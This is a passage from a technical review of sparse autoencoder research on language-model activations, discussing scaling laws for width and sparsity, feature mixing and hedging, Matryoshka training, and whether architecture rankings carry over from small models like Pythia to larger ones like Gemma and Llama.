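An SAE with 2^17 (131,072) latents then has an error of 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42, and one with 2^20 (about a million) has 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. The same calculation for k = 128 gives lower errors:

| Width | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^17 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2^20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

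Using four times as many active latents lowers the error more than making the SAE eight times as wide. At k = 32, the SAE would have to be about nineteen times as wide to match the narrower SAE's error at k = 128. Extra width also helps more when k is larger, because γ is negative. The exponent on n is −0.163 at k = 32 and −0.221 at k = 128, so the benefit of width measured at one k will be wrong for another.

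The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise, which extra latents barely help to reconstruct. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 on GPT-2 small. The law also fails when k is close to the activation dimension d, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

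### Larger subject models need wider SAEs

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 32 on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. SAEs for larger subject models needed more latents to reach a given error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The exponents for GPT-2 small (−0.26) and GPT-4 (−0.163) fit this pattern, although the two fits may have treated the error floor differently.

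If the exponents differ, no constant multiplier can convert a small model's width into the target's. Ignoring the floors, suppose the error is A_S n^(−a_S) on the small model and A_T n^(−a_T) on the target. The two errors are equal when

$$n_T = \left(\frac{A_T}{A_S}\right)^{1/a_T} n_S^{\,a_S/a_T}$$

With the exponents above, a_S/a_T is 1.6, so each doubling of width on the small model corresponds to a tripling on the target.

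Some of this effect may come from L0. If larger models use more features per token, a k of 32 restricts them more, and under the joint law, width helps less when k is small. Gao and colleagues kept k fixed across the series, so they couldn't separate the two causes. The Qwen3 comparison by Koriagin and colleagues can't separate them either, since it used SAEs with the same width and k, which explained less of the variance on the largest model than on the smallest.

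### When k is large compared with d

On a model with few dimensions, a sweep over k can easily include values too large for SAEs to behave normally. As k approaches GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct well by finding the k directions that explain the most variance and using them on most tokens. This is close to principal component analysis and doesn't require finding sparse features.

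Gao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fired. Many latents became dense (active on a large share of tokens) starting at about k = 256, and the effect was much stronger at k = 512. A few dense latents are normal. In all the GPT-2 small SAEs they examined by hand, the two densest latents tracked a token's position in the text and fired on about 35% and 40% of tokens.

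The fitted trends also no longer held in this range. At k = 512, the error depended much less on width. Two quality measures that had been improving with k got worse, as the best single latent detected known concepts less well and removing one latent changed more of the model's output predictions. A third measure, how easily latents could be described, gave a misleadingly good result. In an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, each latent is active on a quarter of tokens on average, and such latents were easy to describe because a pattern that covers so many tokens is trivial.

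A sweep of k from 32 to 512 on GPT-2 small might suggest that 512 is too high, but that would be weak evidence about Llama-3.1-8B, because 512 is two-thirds of GPT-2 small's model dimension (d) and only an eighth of Llama's. If dense latents always appear when k is about a third of d, which is a guess from one model, the limit on k would be roughly 170 for Pythia-70M, 770 for Gemma-2-2B and 1,370 for Llama-3.1-8B.

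### Why the lowest error doesn't identify the best L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features together. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, which instead treats L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

The smallest test used five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each picked up part of the feature they were correlated with, or a negative part when the correlation was negative.

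To see why, suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both have strength 1.

- If a latent points exactly along feature 1, its squared error is 0 when feature 1 is alone and 1 when both are present. The average is 0.40.
- If the latent points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, rescaled to length one, its errors are 0.31 and 0.08. The average is 0.15.

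Training to reduce error therefore favours the mixed latent. (An SAE with one latent for feature 1 and another for the pair would have no error at all, but it still wouldn't have a latent for feature 2.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version. Start with a correct TopK SAE and tilt latent i slightly, by an amount ε, towards feature j. The average error then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

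where A is the event that latent i is among the k active ones while feature j is present but its latent is cut off, and m_i and m_j are the features' strengths. The rate is negative whenever A can happen, so training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. The proof assumes an SAE with no biases and a single matrix for both encoder and decoder. In their experiments with ordinary SAEs, uncorrelated features did not mix, so in practice the effect may require some correlation. Features in real text have plenty.

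A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Someone who picked the SAE with the lower error would reject the correct one. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training recovered the features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

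For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. In the 50-feature test, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0s. On both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, but one of Gemma's curves was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0s, so they recommend the test mainly for ruling out L0s that are too low. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they put the correct L0 at 200 to 250, while most of the published SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

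The experiments are good evidence that very low L0s are harmful, but weaker evidence that each model has a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed less mixed than at 200 and others more mixed, so the best value may differ between latents. The best value also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising k made latents harder to describe as token patterns, even over the range where it improved other scores.

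Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find L0 automatically by adjusting it during training to minimise the similarity between decoder directions. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

### Narrow SAEs also mix features

An SAE that is too narrow has a similar problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If the SAE has no spare latent for a feature, it can still reduce its reconstruction error by adding some of that feature to the latents for related features.

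In one test, an SAE had a single latent for two features. The second feature occurred only when the first did, and in only a fifth of those cases. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second, a mixing called hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the second feature never made the latent fire more often. Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, whereas feature absorption gets worse as it gets wider.

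To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old decoder directions had included parts of features missing from the SAE, those parts should shrink once the new latents learn the features. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected from random directions. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

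In tests on Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders 128 to 65,536 latents wide, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but some remained at 65,536. L0 had only a small effect compared with width.

If a larger subject model has more features, an SAE of the same width leaves more of them without a latent, so hedging should get worse. Nobody seems to have measured this on models of very different sizes. The same applies to the smallest groups in a Matryoshka SAE, since each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, as a narrow SAE does. Group sizes chosen on a small model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

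Width also affects the correct L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, its best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because it could represent only some of the features active on each input. An L0 tuned on a narrow SAE is therefore likely to be too low for a wide one, and setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

### Copying k, k/d or n/d

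Suppose a sweep on Pythia-160M selects k = 32 active latents and a width of 16,384 latents. Both values could be reused unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B, or either could be scaled in proportion to the model's dimension. Llama has 5.3 times as many dimensions, so scaling would raise k to 171 and the width to about 87,000.

No published experiment seems to compare copying k directly with copying k/d. *Sparse but Wrong* found a best L0 of about 200 on both Llama-3.2-1B (2,048 dimensions) and Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions), which is consistent with both rules. Copying k/d would raise k only from 200 to 225, too small a difference for the experiment to detect. *ScopeSAE* scaled k with d and didn't include a fixed k for comparison.

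In theory, k/d is the right quantity for avoiding dense latents, which appear when k is a large fraction of d. But the best k depends on how many features are active at once, and there is no clear reason for that number to grow in proportion to d. It may vary even within one model. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, and suggested that their activations contain more features. They used passages of only 64 tokens, and a k tuned on passages that short may be too low for longer ones.

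When moving to a larger model, copying k/d is still a safer starting point than copying k, because it gives a higher L0, and an L0 that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. Copying n/d at least makes the SAE wider on a larger model, which is necessary according to Gao and colleagues' results. But the number of extra latents needed also depends on the target error, so a fixed ratio is unlikely to be right in general.

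JumpReLU SAEs might remove the need to choose L0 directly. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature test, they settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. If they did the same on language models, a researcher could copy the coefficient from the small model to the target model and let L0 adjust. Nobody seems to have tested this on subject models of different sizes.

### Curved features that use up latents

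So far, we have treated each feature as a single direction that one latent can represent. Some features have several dimensions, such as a circle on which a model arranges the days of the week. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether these curved structures, or manifolds, could use up most of the latents in a wide SAE.

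When SAEs were trained on points from a circle, adding latents made each one cover a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Dividing a feature among many latents in this way is called tiling. If tiling a common feature reduces the loss more than representing a rare one, training will favour tiling.

Their theory treats this as a problem of dividing n latents among features. Feature i, in order of frequency, occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that frequency falls off faster. With n_i latents, its loss is n_i^−β, so a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. In the best division, an extra latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went, which gives

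$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the latents spread out, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to n. If β is smaller than α, the few most common features take a roughly fixed share of all latents, however wide the SAE is. The number of features found then grows only as

$$D(n) \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE 64 times as wide finds only about 18 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

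Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, and the evidence on both is poor. Michaud and colleagues found a β of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, and these points could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Real features vary in strength, so the second case is probably more realistic, and it is the best reason to think tiling is not a serious problem.

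To estimate α, they measured how quickly latent frequencies fall off in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, from which they inferred an α of 0.5 to 0.7. This doesn't follow from their formula, which gives a slope of −(1+α). Under that formula, both slopes would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 for three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Those imply an α between 0 and 0.2, which could be above or below a β of 0.05. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature frequencies, because absorption and tiling change how often latents fire.

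Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly, since latents that tile one feature should have neighbours with very similar decoder directions. Gemma Scope SAEs had few such pairs. Some had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they checked, all those neighbours were dead. These results make heavy tiling of simple shapes like circles unlikely at these widths. They are weaker evidence about shapes with more dimensions, because even with 10,000 random directions in an eight-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is typically only about 0.94.

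### Extrapolating a width curve

The exponent changes with subject-model size, which is one reason not to choose the target's width from a curve of error against width fitted on a small model. The exponent also depends on the layer within a single model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the same kind of law to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The exponent varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. In a separate test on artificial curved surfaces, the rate at which error fell with width depended on a surface's number of dimensions, and the error remaining at the largest width depended on its curvature. A curve fitted at a middle layer of a small model might therefore not apply even to that model's later layers.

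It is also hard to estimate a floor from a narrow range of widths. Most layers in Zaher and colleagues' study had SAEs at only two widths, so they fitted those layers without a floor. Even with four widths, the choice of curve can greatly change the predicted gain from wider SAEs. Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and their fitted law predicts that another eightfold increase in width would add about 0.02 to the explained variance. A curve with Gao and colleagues' exponent of −0.163, drawn through the narrowest and widest of these SAEs, predicts a gain of about 0.05, yet it misses the two in between by only 0.003.

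Short training runs also make width look less useful than it is. In Koriagin and colleagues' results, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised explained variance by 0.034 after 128 million training activations, but by 0.067 after 1.28 billion. (Width can also change which architecture does best, so a width curve for one architecture may not apply to another.)

If tiling occurs, it might start only at widths larger than those in the small-model sweep. The error curve might not reveal it, since the theory predicts a power law both when an SAE is finding new features and when it is mostly tiling old ones. A researcher who wants more features, not just lower error, should also check wide SAEs on the target for groups of latents with similar decoder directions. To choose a width by error, the researcher needs SAEs of at least three widths on the target, at the intended layer and L0, because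 two points can't determine both a slope and a floor.

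## Which architectures keep their rank on larger models

Architectures have mostly kept their reconstruction ranking from small subject models to larger ones. But the largest comparison so far found substantially different patterns on concept-based metrics between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

### Reconstruction rankings have mostly held up

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that their new TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, though they were less confident in the GPT-4 runs. The gap grew with SAE width, so anyone testing only narrow SAEs would have picked the right architecture but underestimated its advantage.

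Gated SAEs beat ReLU SAEs on language models of very different sizes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) tested them on models from GELU-1L to Gemma-7B. The same group's JumpReLU paper focused on Gemma-2-9B, so it gives little evidence about whether JumpReLU's rank depends on model size.

These papers mainly tested whether a new design beat ReLU. SAEBench also compared the newer designs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues included the six main architectures and P-anneal, a ReLU SAE whose penalty gradually shifts from the sum of the latent values towards a count of the active latents. They trained all seven on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0s from 20 to 640. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

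On Gemma, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At L0s from 100 to 500, all but P-anneal and ReLU were nearly equal. The trends on Pythia-160M were consistent with this, so someone who chose an architecture for its reconstruction on Pythia would have lost little reconstruction quality on Gemma.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are also nearly tied on larger models. Korznikov and colleagues trained both at an L0 of 160 on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. On each layer, the two explained the same share of the variance to three decimal places (0.852 and 0.887 on Gemma, 0.805 on Llama). Their one-latent probing scores differed by at most 0.032, about the standard deviation between seeds. When the two are this close, tests on a small model can't identify the better one, but choosing the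 worse one does very little harm.

### Concept-based rankings changed

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL at L0s from about 40 to 200, even though four other architectures reconstructed better. At L0s above 200, it was often no longer the best, and wide ReLU SAEs, which reconstructed worst, had the highest one-latent probing scores of all.

Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption on Pythia-160M than on Gemma. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR, which was clear on Gemma, did not appear on Pythia-160M.

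A researcher choosing between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on Pythia-160M would have picked BatchTopK based on reconstruction, and SCR would have given no reason to change that choice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) compares the two on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. BatchTopK explained 72% of the variance and Matryoshka 70%, but the absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. If absorption is the criterion, choosing BatchTopK has a regret of 0.44.

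### How Matryoshka training works

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as any other SAE, but its latents have a fixed order. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK to choose the active latents, then reconstructed the activation five times, using only the active latents among the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the five errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Bigl\lVert x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i \Bigr\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

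The training loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards general features that are useful on many tokens. The last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can learn much more specific features.

To see why this discourages absorption, return to the example of "starts with S" and "snake", and suppose that the two features are perpendicular directions of strength 1. If the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the snake latent is in the last group, the losses on the token "snake" are:

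| | Both latents active | S absorbed into the snake latent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of each of the four smaller reconstructions | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the full reconstruction | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 4 | 8 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the full reconstruction, so absorption doesn't increase it. In the Matryoshka SAE, the four smaller reconstructions exclude the snake latent, so turning off the S latent doubles the loss. The nested losses discourage absorption only when the two latents are in different groups.

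On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs typically needed one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK SAEs split the same information across three. The extra reconstructions in Matryoshka training increased training time by about 50%.

The number of groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder affects the trade-off between loss recovered and absorption. In shorter runs on Gemma, using three groups improved loss recovered but worsened absorption and SCR, bringing the results closer to BatchTopK's. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly but made loss recovered and automated interpretability much worse. Giving the smaller reconstructions less weight also improved the subject model's predictions but worsened absorption and SCR. Comparisons between Matryoshka and BatchTopK therefore depend partly on the group sizes and weights used, which may suit one subject model better than another.

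### Why the advantage grew with width

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse for every architecture they tested, but only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR got worse for most architectures but generally improved for Matryoshka.

The likely reason is that a wider SAE can fit more specific latents, and each can absorb part of a general one. A 4,000-latent SAE may have no latent for "snake", in which case the general latent for words starting with S still fires on that word. A 65,000-latent SAE may have separate latents for "snake", "Sunday" and "sugar". Matryoshka SAEs can add these latents without losing the general one, because their smaller reconstructions still depend on it.

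Matryoshka may also do better at large widths partly because its smallest group is bigger there. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, that group contains one thirty-second of all latents, or 2,048 at the largest width. With the same proportions, an SAE of width 4,096 would have only 128 latents in its smallest group, and a group that small is especially prone to hedging.

Training length complicates the comparison, because every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens regardless of width. Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.6 implies that an SAE 16 times as wide needs about five times as many tokens to converge. The widest SAEs were therefore probably the furthest from convergence, although this doesn't explain why Matryoshka held up better than the others. An improvement in SCR with width also doesn't prove that a design is good, since ReLU's score rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents but remained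 the lowest.

The effect of width carried over between two larger models. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On both models, wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

Both teams found that designs were easier to tell apart at 65,000 latents than at smaller widths, so a researcher who shrinks the SAE along with the subject model can miss a real difference between architectures. By the formula given earlier, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M multiplies the compute per token by only about 2.5, so there is little reason to test architectures only on narrow SAEs.

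### How strong is the counterexample?

The ranking of architectures reverses most clearly between Pythia and Gemma on spurious correlation removal (SCR), but in an audit, Chanin advises against using this metric to compare similar designs. The evidence that rankings change on larger models is stronger if the rankings on absorption and sparse probing changed too.

Sparse probing gives little evidence about whether architectures keep their rank on larger models. Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores fell in a narrow range on Gemma, so noise alone could easily change the order of architectures between two models.

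Absorption is more informative, because the difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is far too large to be noise. Karvonen and colleagues list absorption among the metrics whose patterns changed on Pythia, but SCR is the only one where they say Matryoshka's advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that concept-based rankings on Pythia-160M poorly predict those on Gemma-2-2B, but weaker evidence that Matryoshka has no benefit on Pythia. Bussmann and colleagues' results don't independently confirm the Gemma ranking, because they used SAEBench's SAEs as baselines and the two papers share authors.

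Karvonen and colleagues' explanation, that Pythia represents the tested concepts more weakly, is plausible, but the SAEs also differed in size relative to their models. Their widths and target L0s were the same for both models, although Gemma has three times as many dimensions as Pythia.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per dimension at the largest width | 85 | 28 |
| L0 of 160 as a share of the dimensions | 21% | 7% |
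| L0 of 640 as a share of the dimensions | 83% | 28% |

The two highest L0 targets on Pythia (320 and 640) are above the level at which dense latents became common on GPT-2 small, which has the same number of dimensions as Pythia. If that level rises in proportion to the number of dimensions, none of the targets on Gemma reach it. Part of the reversal could therefore come from using the same L0 targets on both models. Limiting the Pythia comparison to SAEs with L0s of 20 to 80 would remove most of this difference without new training.

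### Children's stories and chess

Other small testbeds help distinguish between these explanations. Bussmann and colleagues looked for absorption in a four-layer TinyStories model, which also has 768 dimensions. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside specific ones for the names.

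This is a single example, and the researchers didn't score every architecture on the TinyStories model. But it shows that both the fault and the remedy can be found on a very small model if it represents the concept well. The TinyStories model was trained on children's stories, which include a great many sentences about girls called Lily. The example supports Karvonen and colleagues' view that the choice of concepts was a problem on Pythia-160M, and suggests replacing them with concepts that the small model represents well.

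Another option that takes little compute is to use models trained only on chess or Othello games. Researchers know the state of the board after every move, so they can check whether an SAE has latents for facts such as a knight on F3. One score measures how well latents match a list of such facts, and another measures how well the whole board can be reconstructed from the latents. On a chess model with 512 dimensions, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between Matryoshka SAEs and ReLU, P-anneal, Gated or TopK SAEs at L0s up to 150, but Matryoshka did slightly worse above that.

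Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline at high L0s may come partly from having only 512 dimensions, since an L0 of 150 is already 29% of that number. This doesn't explain the tie at lower L0s, which may occur because few of the board facts are special cases of others. For example, a knight on F3 and a bishop on C4 don't imply each other, so neither latent is likely to absorb the other. If so, the chess test is a fair measure of other qualities but poorly suited to detecting the one advantage that Matryoshka training should have.

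### Synthetic activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such special cases into artificial data. Their benchmark generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions:

1. Give each feature a random direction, then move the directions slightly apart to reduce overlap.
2. For every sample, draw a normally distributed number for each feature, with weak correlations between features. The feature is active if its number is above a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be.
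3. Turn off every feature whose parent is inactive. Of each parent's children, keep at most one. The hierarchy has 128 trees with four children per parent and covers 10,880 features.
4. Choose a strength for each active feature, so that children tend to be stronger when their parent is. Multiply each direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

About 34 features are active on an average sample. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE on a real language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. Training one of the 4,096-latent SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

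The feature recovery score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, after pairing each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A second score, F1, measures how well each latent detects its closest feature. It is high only if the latent activates on most occurrences of the feature and gives few false positives.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. As on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka had the best recovery and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU were almost equal. Even Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained with the correct labels. Every feature in this setting was a direction, so the remaining errors can't be due to the model representing its concepts in some other way.

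The ranking stayed mostly stable across changes in the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features were active. The one notable exception was that plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the directions best when feature strengths varied a great deal. Different architectures could therefore work best on two subject models with the same features if feature strengths varied more in one of them.

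The benchmark also shows how having few dimensions can distort a comparison. The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlap between directions to rebuild the activation.

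For N random directions in d dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

or about 0.16 for this benchmark. The number of features hardly matters, since it enters only through a logarithm, but the number of dimensions matters a lot. If Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had the same number of features, those in Pythia would overlap about twice as much. A reconstruction test on Pythia might therefore overrate designs like matching pursuit that can make use of overlap.

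### Two opposite rankings on one benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also tested architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last.

| | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

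Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, so its first place doesn't contradict their results. But both teams tested JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and they disagree about which of the three is best.

The two papers use different recovery scores. Korznikov and colleagues average the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, so one latent can count for several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each latent and each feature count only once.

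The SAEs probably had different widths, too. Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width of theirs, but say they reused the settings from their own artificial data, where the SAE had 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. An SAE with 3,200 latents couldn't average 0.825 over all 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench, because each latent would have to represent about five features, and a direction equally close to five perpendicular ones has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. So they either used a much wider SAE, perhaps with one latent per feature, or averaged over latents instead of features. If they used one latent per feature, their SAEs were about four times as wide as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

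Tuning is another likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for this data, while Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from data with 100 dimensions and no hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave each Matryoshka group a separate auxiliary loss, so that dead latents in a small group learn from that group's error. The separate losses produced better SAEs with fewer dead latents than the standard auxiliary loss, especially at low L0.

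Their reconstruction results also suggest poor training. At k = 20, BatchTopK explained 10 percentage points less variance than TopK, whereas on real models it usually reconstructs slightly better. So BatchTopK probably settled on a bad solution, and Matryoshka may have too, since it usually selects latents in the same way.

On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with random parts came about as close to matching a trained TopK SAE as they did to matching the other architectures. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute TopK's success on artificial data to the simplicity of that setting, and don't treat its lead there as a reason to recommend it. To find out why the two rankings differ, one could train all four architectures at 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, tune each separately, and calculate both recovery scores.

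The ranking changed in this conflict even though the data came from the same source, so differences in tuning and scoring can be enough to reverse a ranking. This also matters for the comparison between Pythia and Gemma, because Karvonen and colleagues used one learning rate (0.0003) for every architecture on both models. Some of the changes in rank might disappear if each architecture had its own best settings on each model.

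### Expander SAEs: a trend that held and a ranking that didn't

Papers that propose new architectures often test them on several subject models to show that they scale. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) does this for a design that stores far fewer numbers than an ordinary SAE. Each latent's output direction has only s nonzero entries out of d, in randomly chosen positions that stay fixed during training, so an SAE with n latents has sn decoder values to learn instead of dn. The encoder uses the same weights, and TopK selects the active latents.

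Expander SAEs with more entries per latent generally had better reconstruction on Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. This is evidence about one design, and it doesn't show that someone on a fixed budget should prefer an Expander SAE to an ordinary one. The smallest version, with seven entries per latent, kept 86% of an ordinary SAE's loss recovered on Pythia-70M and 84% on a middle layer of Qwen, but only about 63% on a middle layer of Llama.

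Mendoza-Smith trained ordinary SAEs with fewer latents to match the number of decoder values in Expander SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the Expander SAEs scored 0.10 to 0.21 higher in loss recovered than these narrow SAEs, but the narrow SAEs scored higher on both larger models.

Mendoza-Smith attributes most of this reversal to the encoder. To test this, he kept the trained decoders and replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that chooses one latent at a time and recalculates the values of all chosen latents after each choice. The table gives loss recovered at layer 12 of each model, with k = 64.

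| Model and entries per latent | Expander, own encoder | Narrow SAE, own encoder | Expander, matching pursuit | Narrow SAE, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 30 | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 102 | 0.919 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 30 | 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 102 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.880 |

The encoder explains the gap well with 30 entries per latent, since the better method nearly closes the gap on Llama and reverses it on Qwen. With 102 entries, about 70% of the gap remains on both models, so the encoder can't be the main cause there.

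Short training may partly explain why the Pythia-70M ranking did not hold on Qwen and Llama. The runs lasted 5,000 steps of 256 activations, or 1.28 million activations, compared with 500 million tokens for the SAEs in SAEBench. On the larger models, the Expander SAEs had 16,384 latents, and the average latent was active about 5,000 times. In a narrow SAE with 240 latents, it was active about 340,000 times. The Expander SAEs on Pythia-70M had only 4,096 latents, so each latent got four times as many examples as on the larger models. Longer runs on Qwen and Llama might restore the Pythia ranking, but for now, choosing a design from the Pythia-70M results gives the wrong choice at equal size.

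### A concept-based ranking that carried over

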